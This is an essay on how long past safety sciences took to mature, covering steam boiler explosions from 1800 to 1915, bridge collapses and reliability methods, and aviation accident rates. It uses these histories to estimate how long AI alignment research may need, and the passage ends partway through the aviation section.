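# How long safety sciences took to mature in past engineering fields, and what that implies for AI alignment

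## What it means for a safety science to be mature

A safety science is the theory, methods and institutions a field uses to predict and prevent harmful failures of what it builds. Structural engineers have one for bridges, and other fields have theirs for aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines and chemical plants. Most of these sciences arrived well after the technology did, because it took a long time to work out why some of the things people built had failed. AI alignment is a young field that attempts to provide something similar for artificial intelligence. One way to guess how long it will need is to look at how long the older sciences took.

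Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. This is hard partly because developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on examples and feedback until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing out its rules of behaviour line by line. They can't tell from a good score how the system will behave in situations the training did not cover. While a system has modest abilities, people can check its work and correct it, but checking gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the people checking it. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

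The historical argument about alignment has three steps:

1. Past safety sciences took decades to mature.
2. Alignment resembles them in the respects that matter.
3. So alignment will probably take decades as well.

Estimating how long AI alignment will take to mature from how long older safety sciences took is reasoning from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate a new one. Critics mostly question whether the older fields are comparable to alignment. AI systems might shorten the research by doing much of it themselves, or alignment might lack the kind of failure that people survive and learn from, which would make the older fields too hopeful a guide. How long the older fields took is also open to dispute, because the count depends on what "mature" means.

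The number of years matters to anyone who helps decide how fast AI should advance, such as a government writing rules or a company deciding when to train its next model. They are in effect comparing the time until somebody builds systems whose serious mistakes nobody could reverse with the time alignment needs. If alignment needs five years, ordinary caution might be enough, but if it needs fifty, either development slows enormously or people build such systems without the science. Some advocates favour slowing AI down for a decade, which makes sense only if alignment needs roughly a decade more than it would otherwise have.

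### A yardstick

In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, Mary Shaw (1990), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined older engineering fields to see what software engineering might become, and judged that it was not yet a true engineering discipline. A table from National Academies Press lays out her three stages. In the craft stage, virtuosos and amateurs work by intuition and brute force, and pass on know-how casually. In the commercial stage, skilled craftsmen follow established procedures and refine them as they go. In the professional engineering stage, educated professionals work from analysis and theory.

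In Shaw's account, a field moves along this path through exchange between commercial practice and science, and especially through people writing knowledge down in a form that others can use. According to InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report of a talk she gave in Amsterdam, one mark of engineering is that analysis of a design predicts the properties of the finished product. In her slides for a lecture on the same theme, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Shaw says more plainly that engineering lets ordinary people do what used to take a virtuoso.

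Samuel Redwine and William Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985) traced software technologies, including the Unix operating system, from first idea to general use. As Pfleeger (1998) describes it, their model starts with basic research and concept formulation, continues through development and then trials inside and outside the originating group, and ends with popularization, first to 40 percent of the community and then to 70 percent. According to Pfleeger's summary, technologies took an average of 17 years to get from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin, with the fastest taking 11 years and the slowest 23. Once developed, a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available.

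Both accounts concern engineering in general, and neither deals much with harm. A discipline could be mature by Shaw's account and still cause many deaths. But the two accounts provide most of what a standard for safety sciences needs, and the rest is not hard to add.

The first marker of a maturing safety science is that people recognise the hazard, and we measure the time to maturity from that point. The second, taken from Shaw, is that engineers can predict a failure before they build something. The third is a binding standard. It combines Shaw's codified knowledge with Redwine and Riddle's interest in how far a method spreads, since a rule that builders must follow is often how a method reaches practitioners who are reluctant to adopt it. The fourth is independent investigation or inspection by somebody who gains nothing from a favourable finding. This marker is not on Shaw's list, but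 safety needs it because owners and builders have a strong incentive to blame bad luck or the operator.

The fifth marker is that harm stays low while designs change. A trade that keeps making the same object can become safe by fixing its faults one at a time, with little understanding of any of them. It finds out how much it understands when someone introduces a new design.

These five maturity markers were put together to compare the fields discussed here and are not an accepted standard. Another writer could reasonably use fewer or more, or weight them differently. The effect of that choice is easiest to see in a single case.

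### Steam boilers, 1800 to 1915

The steam boiler is a useful example because its history is documented more or less from beginning to end, and because Leveson (1992), a software engineer, has already used it to warn her colleagues that they were repeating the boiler-makers' mistakes. The IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted her paper, *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*.

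James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton ran their engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he thought the boilers would explode. After their patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States were soon running high-pressure engines. Trevithick and others used more than 30 pounds per square inch, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. A boiler blew up at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. The boy in charge had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve, according to the historian Richard Hills, quoted in Yodaiken's *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

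People recognised the danger of boiler explosions by 1803 at the latest, and Watt had foreseen it, but recognising it did not help much. Engineers quickly learned how steam acted in the cylinder, which produced the power, but Leveson stresses how little they learned over the same years about the more dangerous part, the boiler. They fitted safety valves, and fusible plugs meant to melt and give warning if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Some operators put bricks on the valves to get more pressure, and designers in any case poorly understood what happened inside a boiler. The US Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people.

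Serious research into boiler explosions began in 1830, when the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, appointed a committee of seventeen. The Institute had offered a medal in 1827 for a way of making boilers safer, but nobody won it. The committee expected to have no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Then Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Congress had asked him to look into explosions after about sixty people died on the *Helen McGregor*. The experiments would cost about $1,500, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, and this was the first time the federal government had advanced funds for private research.

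The committee built a small glass boiler, with gauges for temperature and water level, and a larger iron one inside a brick furnace. They used these to test popular explanations for boiler explosions. When they injected water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. This contradicted a reputable engineer's claim that the water would flash into steam violently enough to burst the boiler. The experiments also refuted the theory that water broke up into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. The committee then burst boilers in an abandoned quarry by feeding them steam gradually, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could do this.

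The team also found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in the fusible plugs, and what remained no longer gave the same protection. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube. Meanwhile a second group under Walter Johnson built its own machines to measure how heat affects the strength of iron, steel and copper. The reports went to Congress in 1836 and 1837, with guidance on design, materials, valves and maintenance, and a request for inspection and minimum standards.

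Congress passed the Act of 1838 only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed at least 150 people. The Act required an inspection every six months but gave the inspectors no criteria. Their only income was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. Under the Act of 1852, the government paid for inspections, and once a year an inspector filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler under this test splits or leaks instead of exploding. The 1852 Act also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a safety valve in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers.

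The historian John G. Burke's 1966 article, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, described this as an unregulated system that failed until the government regulated it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tested that account against deaths per distance travelled on the western rivers. Its yearly figures average about 0.24 deaths per million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.10 in 1847–51 and 0.03 in 1853–60. The boats were therefore getting safer well before the 1852 law, and became much safer after it. A statistical model in the paper, with a term for each law, showed a clear effect for the 1852 law and none for the 1838 law.

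The 1852 result calls for a little caution because boat owners had recently adopted the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft, so when the boat stopped, they stopped too, the water level dropped, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Glass water gauges also came into use around then. Langlois and colleagues grant that they cannot rule out causes other than the law, though they think the yearly water test accounts for much of the result.

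The Act covered steamboats but not locomotives or the boilers in factories, hotels and basements. It also did not end disasters on the river. The *Sultana* blew up near Memphis in 1865, and more than 1,500 people died.

In Britain, according to Bartrip, private bodies inspected boilers on land. The engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester in 1855, partly to keep the government out, and its inspectors examined members' boilers and gave advice. If a boiler burst after they had passed it, the association lost nothing. Some steam users disliked that, and from 1859 insurance companies offered inspection along with a policy that paid out if the boiler burst. This gave insurers a reason to inspect well, but often a weak one. Many users took out a policy for perhaps £100 just to get the cheap inspection that came with it, and insurers sometimes did not bother to inspect for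 policies that small. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 486 in the 1850s to 710 in the 1860s. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise, but from about 1840 to 1869 deaths grew faster than the horse-power of the engines.

Britain eventually enforced high standards, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people there, compared with 383 in the United States. Typical boiler pressure in American factories had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers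 Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). ASME published the 1914 edition of its Boiler Code in 1915. It describes the 114-page book as the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

### Thirty-five, fifty or 115 years

| Maturity marker | When boilers reached it | Years after 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Watt's warnings; Greenwich explosion, 1803 | 0–3 |
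| Failure predictable before building | Franklin Institute reports, 1836–37 | about 35 |
| Binding standard | US passenger steamboats, 1852; Massachusetts, 1907; ASME code, 1915 | about 50, or 107 to 115 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | US steamboats, 1852; Manchester association, 1855 | 50–55 |
| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Britain, by about 1905; later in the United States | 105 or more |

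How long boiler safety took to mature depends on what counts as maturity. It took 35 years if maturity means having the knowledge, which came with the Franklin Institute's work, 50 if it means working inspection under an enforceable law, and 115 if it means a comprehensive standard for boilers wherever they are located. The answer also depends on the starting point. Counting from around 1700, when Thomas Newcomen designed the first practical piston engine, adds a century to each figure.

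None of the three figures is quite reliable. Thirty-five years is too short, because Leveson dates a proper understanding of how steam forms in a boiler to well after the middle of the century, and even in 1905 a manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler said that the defect at Brockton had been "impossible to discover". The fifty-year figure applies to only one use of boilers in one country. The 115-year figure reflects American politics at least as much as boiler science, because Britain had 14 deaths in the same year that the United States had 383, which suggests that the United States was by then mostly failing to do what Britain already did. Explosions of pressure vessels are extremely rare today, and Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes the progress towards that as largely empirical for many decades, with designers learning from their own accidents and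 other people's.

All the answers are still measured in decades, so the first step of the argument holds in this case, but only loosely. A government that expects alignment to take 35 years would be unlikely to choose the same policy as one that expects it to take 115.

Leveson cared more about the pattern than the dates. She argued that software, too, had advanced faster than the methods for making it safe, that engineers relied on protective techniques with untested assumptions, and that operators took the blame. She preferred making the technology safer to holding it back. Watt's campaign had only delayed high-pressure steam in Britain, and she thought a better example was Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who responded to the dangers of high voltage by designing safety devices for it. But she said that computers, unlike boilers, were beginning to control systems where even a few accidents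 might be disastrous.

### What the years consist of

Much of the difference between 35 and 115 years comes from adding together two kinds of delay. Discovery lag is the time from first meeting a hazard to knowing how to prevent it, and adoption lag is the time from then until prevention is routine. *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (1993), a Software Engineering Institute report, draws a related distinction for software between research, product development, and adoption by organisations.

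If the Franklin Institute reports count as the discovery, the discovery lag for boilers was about 34 years, from Greenwich to 1837. The adoption lag was then 15 years for American passenger steamboats and 78 years for boilers in general, and those 78 years are about two thirds of the whole period. These figures probably understate the adoption lag, because some of the safety measures were proposed before the reports. In 1817 a panel advising the Philadelphia city council recommended two safety valves, one of them locked, and a pressure test of every boiler, like the test gunsmiths gave to barrels, although it did not know why boilers exploded. The state legislature ignored the proposals, and the locked valve and the pressure test became federal law 35 years later.

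Some of the adoption lag occurred because findings did not reach the people who needed them. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few of the men working on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents had 10,000 copies of long abstracts from it printed. The rest of the lag came from resistance within industry. In 1871 a committee of the British Parliament, in which factory owners were well represented, decided that compulsory inspection would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. In 1914 some American boiler manufacturers fought the ASME code because it limited steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules for themselves. More science would not have removed either obstacle. Software has a milder form of the same lag. DACS (2021), a survey of how new software techniques reach common practice, finds that proven ideas more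 often than not take many years to become standard.

For alignment, a long discovery lag would mean that nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, whatever they are willing to spend, while a long adoption lag would mean that somebody knows how but others build systems without using the method. The adoption lag may not be as long as it was for boilers. The United States had some 100,000 boilers by 1890, owned by a great many people and firms, and far fewer organisations can build the most capable AI systems. But boiler owners delayed because safety cost money and a competitor might skip it, and even a small number of AI developers could have the same motive.

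Calendar time is also a poor measure of research effort. In the 27 years between the Greenwich explosion and 1830, hardly anyone did organised experiments on why boilers burst. The work that followed took nearly seven years. If all seventeen members of the committee had done nothing else, their effort would have come to at most about 120 person-years, and they had other work to do. Frederick Graff ran the Philadelphia waterworks, and Matthias Baldwin built locomotives. So for most of the discovery lag, hardly anyone was studying the problem, and a richer or more worried country might have had the same reports by 1815.

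Adding people does not necessarily shorten research in proportion. A team of sixty could put in 120 person-years in two years, but it might not get the Franklin Institute's results in that time. Johnson had to build a machine before he could measure the strength of hot iron. Engineers also did not fully understand corrosion in boilers, which takes years to develop regardless of how many people study it.

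## What bridge collapses show about structural engineering

In 1800 nobody had a useful theory of why boilers burst, but mathematicians had worked out a good deal about how beams and columns fail before anyone built a large iron bridge. Large iron bridges still collapsed, and governments held public inquiries into the worst cases. The inquiries left an unusually detailed record of what engineers did not know and when. They are a poorer guide to how safe bridges were in general, because they covered only bridges that collapsed.

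### Theory before iron

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo asked how much weight would break a beam that sticks out from a wall. He correctly found that a beam's strength grows with its width and with the square of its depth, which is why a plank carries more on its edge than lying flat. But he assumed that every part of the breaking cross-section pulls equally hard, when the top is actually stretched and the bottom compressed. For an elastic beam, his method gives three times the true strength. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had analyzed the problem correctly by 1773, 135 years later.

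Leonhard Euler dealt with columns in 1744. A long, thin column under load usually bows sideways before it crushes, and once it bows, the load bends it further. For a column that can pivot at both ends, this buckling starts at a load of

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how far the cross-section spreads out from its centre, and L is the column's length. If the length doubles, the column buckles at a quarter of the load. The strength of the material does not appear in the formula at all, so a designer who switches to a stronger steel of the same stiffness gains nothing.

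Builders made little use of Euler's formula for about a century. Their stone piers and timber posts were mostly thick enough to crush before they buckled, and nobody had good measurements of the stiffness of materials, which the formula requires. In 1826 Claude-Louis Navier published his lectures to engineering students in Paris, which turned the theory of bending into a design method in which engineers calculated the stress in each part and kept it below a safe limit. But British engineers mostly learned on the job, and they judged a design mainly by whether similar structures were still standing.

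### What the inquiries found

The Dee Bridge at Chester carried a railway on cast-iron beams, joined end to end to span almost 100 feet, with wrought-iron ties meant to strengthen them. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, writes in American Scientist (2004) that the government's inspector disliked this kind of bridge but passed it in 1846, more or less because so many others seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed in 1847, just after workers had added gravel to the roadbed. Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates failures, attributes the collapse to the beams buckling sideways and twisting. He writes in *The 30-year failure cycle* that the ties added to the load on the beams. Navier's book would not have helped much, because nobody published a theory of this kind of buckling until 1899. A royal commission investigated the use of iron in railway bridges,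 and engineers turned to wrought iron for long spans.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in a storm in December 1879, with a train and 75 passengers on it. The court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing and fastenings. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck the bridge that night. In 1881 a government committee recommended that engineers design railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. Investigators still argue about the cause. Petroski describes a more recent study of photographs of the wreckage. The study found many broken lugs and suggested that passing trains had been loosening the structure for some time.

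The Quebec Bridge, designed to have the world's longest cantilever span at 1,800 feet, collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. The royal commission found that the engineers had organised the work badly and had not taken the bridge's size seriously enough. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer in charge, never visited the site. The steel members that failed had buckled. Euler had published a formula for buckling 163 years earlier, but it describes a single solid column, and these members were separate steel ribs joined by a light lattice that was too weak. The commission concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge without using a lot of extra metal.

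The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had even less excuse, because engineers had once known about the danger. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed those failures and added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables. These worked so well that by the 1900s designers had largely stopped thinking about wind-driven motion, and they gradually left out the stiffening. Leon Moisseiff's deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and its span was 72 times its width. Several other bridges had already moved unexpectedly. In 1940 a wind of 42 miles per hour destroyed the Tacoma bridge, and the investigators concluded that its design had followed accepted practice. The collapse led to research on how wind affects long, slender structures, and the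 replacement bridge had stiffening trusses again.

Around 1970, several bridges built with steel box girders, which are long hollow beams made of thin welded plates, collapsed. One at Milford Haven in Wales fell during construction and killed four people, and a few months later the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne fell and killed 35. Firth recounts in *Learning from history* that another collapse, near Koblenz in Germany, killed 12 in November 1971. Brady attributes the failures to slight errors in the shape of the plates and to stresses left by welding, which made the plates buckle.

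The British government appointed a committee under the scientist Alec Merrison in December 1970 and had interim rules for checking designs seven months later. The minister then partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 more, although he thought the risk to bridges in service was very slight (Hansard, 1971). By December 1972, 56 bridges were fully open and 19 still had traffic restrictions until they could be strengthened (Hansard, 1972). The final report of 1973 recommended independent checks of both the design and the method of construction, a clear division of responsibility, and enough qualified supervisors on site.

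This adoption lag was far shorter than the 78 years between the Franklin Institute's reports and a general boiler code. It helped that the government controlled the trunk roads and agreed to pay for strengthening their bridges. There was still some resistance. One member of Parliament asked what would be left of the box girder's economic advantages, and articles in *The Guardian* questioned whether the rules were valid.

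### A failure every thirty years

In a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker identified the Dee, Tay, Quebec, Tacoma and box-girder collapses as examples of one process. In the early bridges of a type, some effect is too small to matter, and designers reasonably leave it out of their calculations. As later designers make the bridges longer and lighter, the effect grows. By then few people remember the method's limits, and eventually a bridge fails because its designer, in Sibly and Walker's words, "simply extended the design method once too often", perhaps while following the accepted rules throughout.

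The five collapses happened in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. They offered this as a point for discussion and accepted that the interval might be a coincidence. Petroski went further and used the interval to make forecasts.

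Sibly and Walker chose the five collapses from 143 accidents because they fitted a description, and it would not be hard to find five evenly spaced accidents in a set that large. If the five had been the only candidates, such regular gaps would be surprising, because they vary by only two or three years, while the gaps between random events that happen once every thirty years on average vary by about thirty. Which accidents fit the description is also somewhat debatable. West Gate looks at least as much like a case of bad practice as of a new kind of behaviour. Workers there loaded a span with weights to correct an error in its curve, which buckled a plate, and then removed bolts to straighten the buckle. The royal commission found "no unexpected failure of new or untested material", as quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *Utterly Unnecessary*, and blamed miscalculation, poor communication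 and inefficiency.

The forecasts have done worse than the original pattern. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, Petroski predicted in the early 1990s that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to a tower, would fail catastrophically around 2000. No such bridge did. He proposed instead that two footbridges fulfilled the prediction: London's Millennium Bridge and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which had swayed on its opening day in 1999.

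The Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed within three days because it swayed from side to side. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and footbridge designers had ignored this. When the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The bridge reopened in February 2002, after engineers added dampers.

The swaying of the footbridge in 2000 fits Sibly and Walker's process very well. There was even a warning in 1975, when the Auckland Harbour Bridge swayed under a crowd of protesters. But it shouldn't count as a test of the thirty-year interval, because Petroski had predicted a catastrophic failure of a different type of bridge, and the footbridge did not fall or kill anyone. After a highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because the cause was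 undersized connecting plates. A forecast that can be met by a swaying footbridge in 2000 or possibly a collapse in 2007 is too loose to be of much use. Petroski's next predicted failure is due in about 2030.

The interval is probably a coincidence, or at least nobody has shown otherwise, but the process behind it seems real. That process matters for alignment because AI developers also scale up designs that have worked so far, and an effect too small to notice in one system may be important in a larger one. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski, 1995) suggests that the lessons of past failures had the least influence during long periods of rapid technical change.

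### From safety factors to reliability

Engineers traditionally guarded against failure with a safety factor, the strength of a part divided by the load they expected it to carry. A factor of four means the part should hold four times the expected load. This single factor had to cover weak material, unusual loads and mistakes in the calculation, and engineers chose it largely by experience. They also could not tell from it how likely the part was to fail.

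Reliability methods, which researchers developed from the 1940s onwards, treat strength and load as quantities that vary. The basic measure is the reliability index, usually written β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a beam has a mean strength of 325 and a mean load of 200, in the same units, with standard deviations of 30 and 20. The average margin is 125. The variances are 900 and 400, so the standard deviation of the margin is √1,300, or about 36, and

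β = 125 / 36 ≈ 3.5

The beam fails if the margin drops below zero, which is about 3.5 standard deviations below its average. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 2.6 in 10,000.

The safety factor here, calculated from the means, is 325 / 200, or about 1.6. If both standard deviations double and the means stay the same, the safety factor does not change, but β falls to about 1.7 and the chance of failure rises roughly 160-fold, to about 4 percent.

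Code writers choose a target for β and work backwards to the factors designers use to increase the assumed loads and reduce the assumed strengths. Most designers never calculate a probability. The American highway bridge code of 1994 used a target of about 3.5. In Britain, the 1980s bridge standard BS 5400 also used separate factors for loads and strengths, and its part on steel replaced the Merrison rules, according to Standards for Highways.

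These calculations only cover the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include. A reliability index for Tacoma Narrows based on its weight and traffic could have looked excellent. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010), a review of a book by the German engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes his view that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures he studied. Most came from possibilities that nobody had considered, or from what looks in hindsight like rashness. Computers have since made the calculations much more detailed by dividing a structure into many small pieces, a method called finite element analysis, but engineers still have to decide which kinds of failure to check for.

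Sir Alfred Pugsley, a British structural engineer, tried to address this gap by looking at the circumstances of a project. In *The prediction of proneness to structural accidents* (Pugsley, 1973), he used past failures to draw up a list of warning signs, including new materials, unusual construction methods, an inexperienced team, and financial or political pressure. Engineers can use the list to judge broadly how accident-prone a new structure is, even before they know how it might fail. It gives no probability, and two engineers might well disagree about the same bridge, but it would probably have raised concerns about Quebec and West Gate.

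### A known risk on an old bridge

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and killed six highway workers. Engineers had known for decades that a ship could bring down a bridge. In 1980 a freighter hit the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and brought down 1,200 feet of it, killing 35 people.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) responded in 1991 with a method for calculating the risk. The method multiplies the number of ships that pass each year by the chance that a ship goes off course, the chance that it then hits the bridge, and the chance that the impact causes a collapse. For the most important bridges, the result should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. The federal government has required the designs of new bridges to account for this risk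 since 1994. For existing bridges, AASHTO only recommended an assessment, in 1991 and again in 2009.

The Key Bridge was older than the requirement, and Maryland never did the assessment. When federal investigators did the calculation after the collapse, they found an annual risk of nearly 3 in 1,000, almost 30 times the threshold, according to a statement from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025). A Maryland highway agency had sat on the committee that developed the 2009 guidance, according to a footnote in NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). The investigators found another 68 bridges in 19 states without a current assessment.

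The Maryland Transportation Authority maintains that the ship alone was at fault, according to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*. The investigators traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire, but they also listed the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause of the collapse and the deaths. According to them, Maryland would have learned of the danger from the assessment in time to reduce it. The discovery lag was therefore 11 years, from 1980 to 1991, and the adoption lag for existing bridges had reached 33 years and was still growing when the bridge fell.

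### Dating the field

We can measure how long the safety science of metal railway bridges took to mature from the Dee bridge collapse in 1847, although suspension bridges had been failing in the wind for decades by then.

| Maturity marker | When bridge engineering reached it | Years after 1847 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Dee Bridge, 1847 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before building | Simple bending, 1826; wind-driven motion, after 1940; thin steel box girders, 1971–73 | already reached for simple beams; about 125 for box girders |
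| Binding standard | Wind pressure on British railway bridges, from 1881; box-girder rules, 1971–73; ship collisions with new US bridges, 1994 | 34 to 147 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | Royal commission after the Dee, 1847; independent design checks in Britain, from the early 1970s | 0, or about 125 |
| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Arguably since the mid-1970s | about 130 |

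The last date is the most doubtful. The best evidence for it is that Petroski's forecast failed. When engineers made cable-stayed bridges much longer in the 1990s, the cables vibrated in ways nobody had expected, but engineers fitted dampers before any completed bridge fell. In the earlier cases, people had mostly ignored such warnings. Petroski was not reassured, because engineers were treating the vibration without fully understanding it. Serious collapses have also happened since, such as that of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, which killed 43 people in 2018. But that was an old bridge with corroded cables, rather than a new design extended beyond its safe limits.

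On this reckoning, bridge engineering took about 125 to 130 years to mature. Much of that time passed between collapses, while bridges stood and engineers had little reason to think their methods were missing anything. They did not spend most of it working on problems they couldn't solve. Merrison's committee needed seven months to write usable rules once two bridges had fallen.

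## What a century of accident rates shows about commercial aviation

Airlines and governments have counted flights, passengers and deaths for most of the history of commercial flying, whereas nobody kept a running count of bridges and collapses. The aviation records let us measure how fast flying became safer and see whether the improvement ever levelled off.

The earliest figures are rough. The safety analyst Paul Hayes, in *2012 the safest year ever for air travel again*, estimates that in the late 1930s one passenger died for every 50,000 carried on US airlines, and perhaps one for every 10,000 worldwide. In 1943 the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright warned the US government that if this rate continued, the growth expected after the war would cause enough crashes to limit the industry. Airlines therefore had a commercial reason to become safer, which factory owners with boilers mostly lacked.

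### Per mile, per flight or per boarding

The best-known statistics about flying count deaths per mile or kilometre. US airlines had 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles between 2000 and 2009, compared with 7.3 for cars, according to the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines (IATA, 2018). This measure is reasonable for comparing flying with driving, since the traveller has to cover the distance either way, but it is a poor way to judge whether flying has become safer, because most of the danger comes near take-off and landing.

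In *Measure for Measure* (2007), MIT statistician Arnold Barnett looked at the 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jets from 1987 to 2006. Only one began at cruising altitude. By his reasoning, flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is nearly the same. If airlines flew longer routes, deaths per mile would fall even if no flight became safer.

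Fatal accidents per million flights avoids this problem but creates another, because it gives a crash that kills one passenger in 300 the same weight as one that kills all 300. Barnett long preferred the death risk per flight, which is the chance that somebody who picks a flight at random will die on it:

Q = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / N

N is the number of flights, k is the number of fatal accidents, and each x is the fraction of passengers who died in one of those accidents. A crash that kills every passenger counts as 1 whether the plane is full or nearly empty.

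In *Airline Safety*, Barnett (2018) switched from death risk per flight to deaths per boarding, which is passengers killed divided by passengers carried. Death risk per flight overstated the danger to a typical passenger, because more passengers are on large planes and the planes that had fatal accidents in 2008–17 carried an average of 62 people, compared with 102 for all flights. Barnett wondered why it had taken him 40 years to see this. In the safest group of countries, the risk was 1 in 24.3 million per flight and 1 in 33.2 million per boarding.

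Measures of safety can even move in opposite directions. In the US figures for 1987–2006, Barnett found that death risk per flight had a correlation of 0.56 with deaths per passenger carried, but −0.18 with the rate of all accidents, most of which kill nobody. Years with higher accident rates therefore tended to have a slightly lower death risk per flight.

### A halving every nine years

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) has the longest series on a consistent measure. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures, which include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The halving times in the last column are calculated from these figures and the midpoints of the periods.

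| Period | Death risk per boarding | Halving time since previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 9.1 years |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 12.6 years |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 9.5 years |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 6.5 years |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 9.4 years |

Over the whole series the risk fell by a factor of 39. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, so the yearly decline r satisfies

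(1 − r)^47.5 = 1/39

which gives r ≈ 7.4 percent, or a halving every nine years.

A steady percentage decline has no point at which the field becomes mature, so the date depends on the threshold chosen. Aviation's risk fell below one in a million in about 1988 and below one in ten million in about 2016. At this rate, each tenfold reduction in risk takes another 30 years. Earlier data don't show a point of maturity either, because Hayes' rough figure for the 1930s implies that the risk was already halving about every seven years before the series begins.

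The early safety records of new designs give a better clue. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three Comets broke up in the air within two years. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a 777 crash until 2013. The Boeing 787 entered service in 2011 and had its first fatal crash in 2025. Sometime between the Comet and the 777, manufacturers learned to build new airliners that were safe from the start.

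### What made flying safer

Engineers learned part of this from the Comet. After one broke up near Elba in January 1954, the airline modified the others without knowing the cause and put them back into service in March. Another broke up near Naples two weeks later. Government scientists at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of successive flights. They used water, as boiler inspectors did, because a rupture would release far less energy than with compressed air. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated stress had grown a crack from the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, a process called metal fatigue.

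Engineers had known about fatigue in railway axles for a century, and de Havilland had tested the Comet for it. Its test cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, but the company had earlier loaded the cabin to twice its normal pressure. This stretched the metal at the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet carrying passengers. After the inquiry, manufacturers tested whole airframes for fatigue, and from 1956 American rules let them show instead that an aircraft could survive a crack in any one part. Nobody has isolated the effect of these changes on the accident rate.

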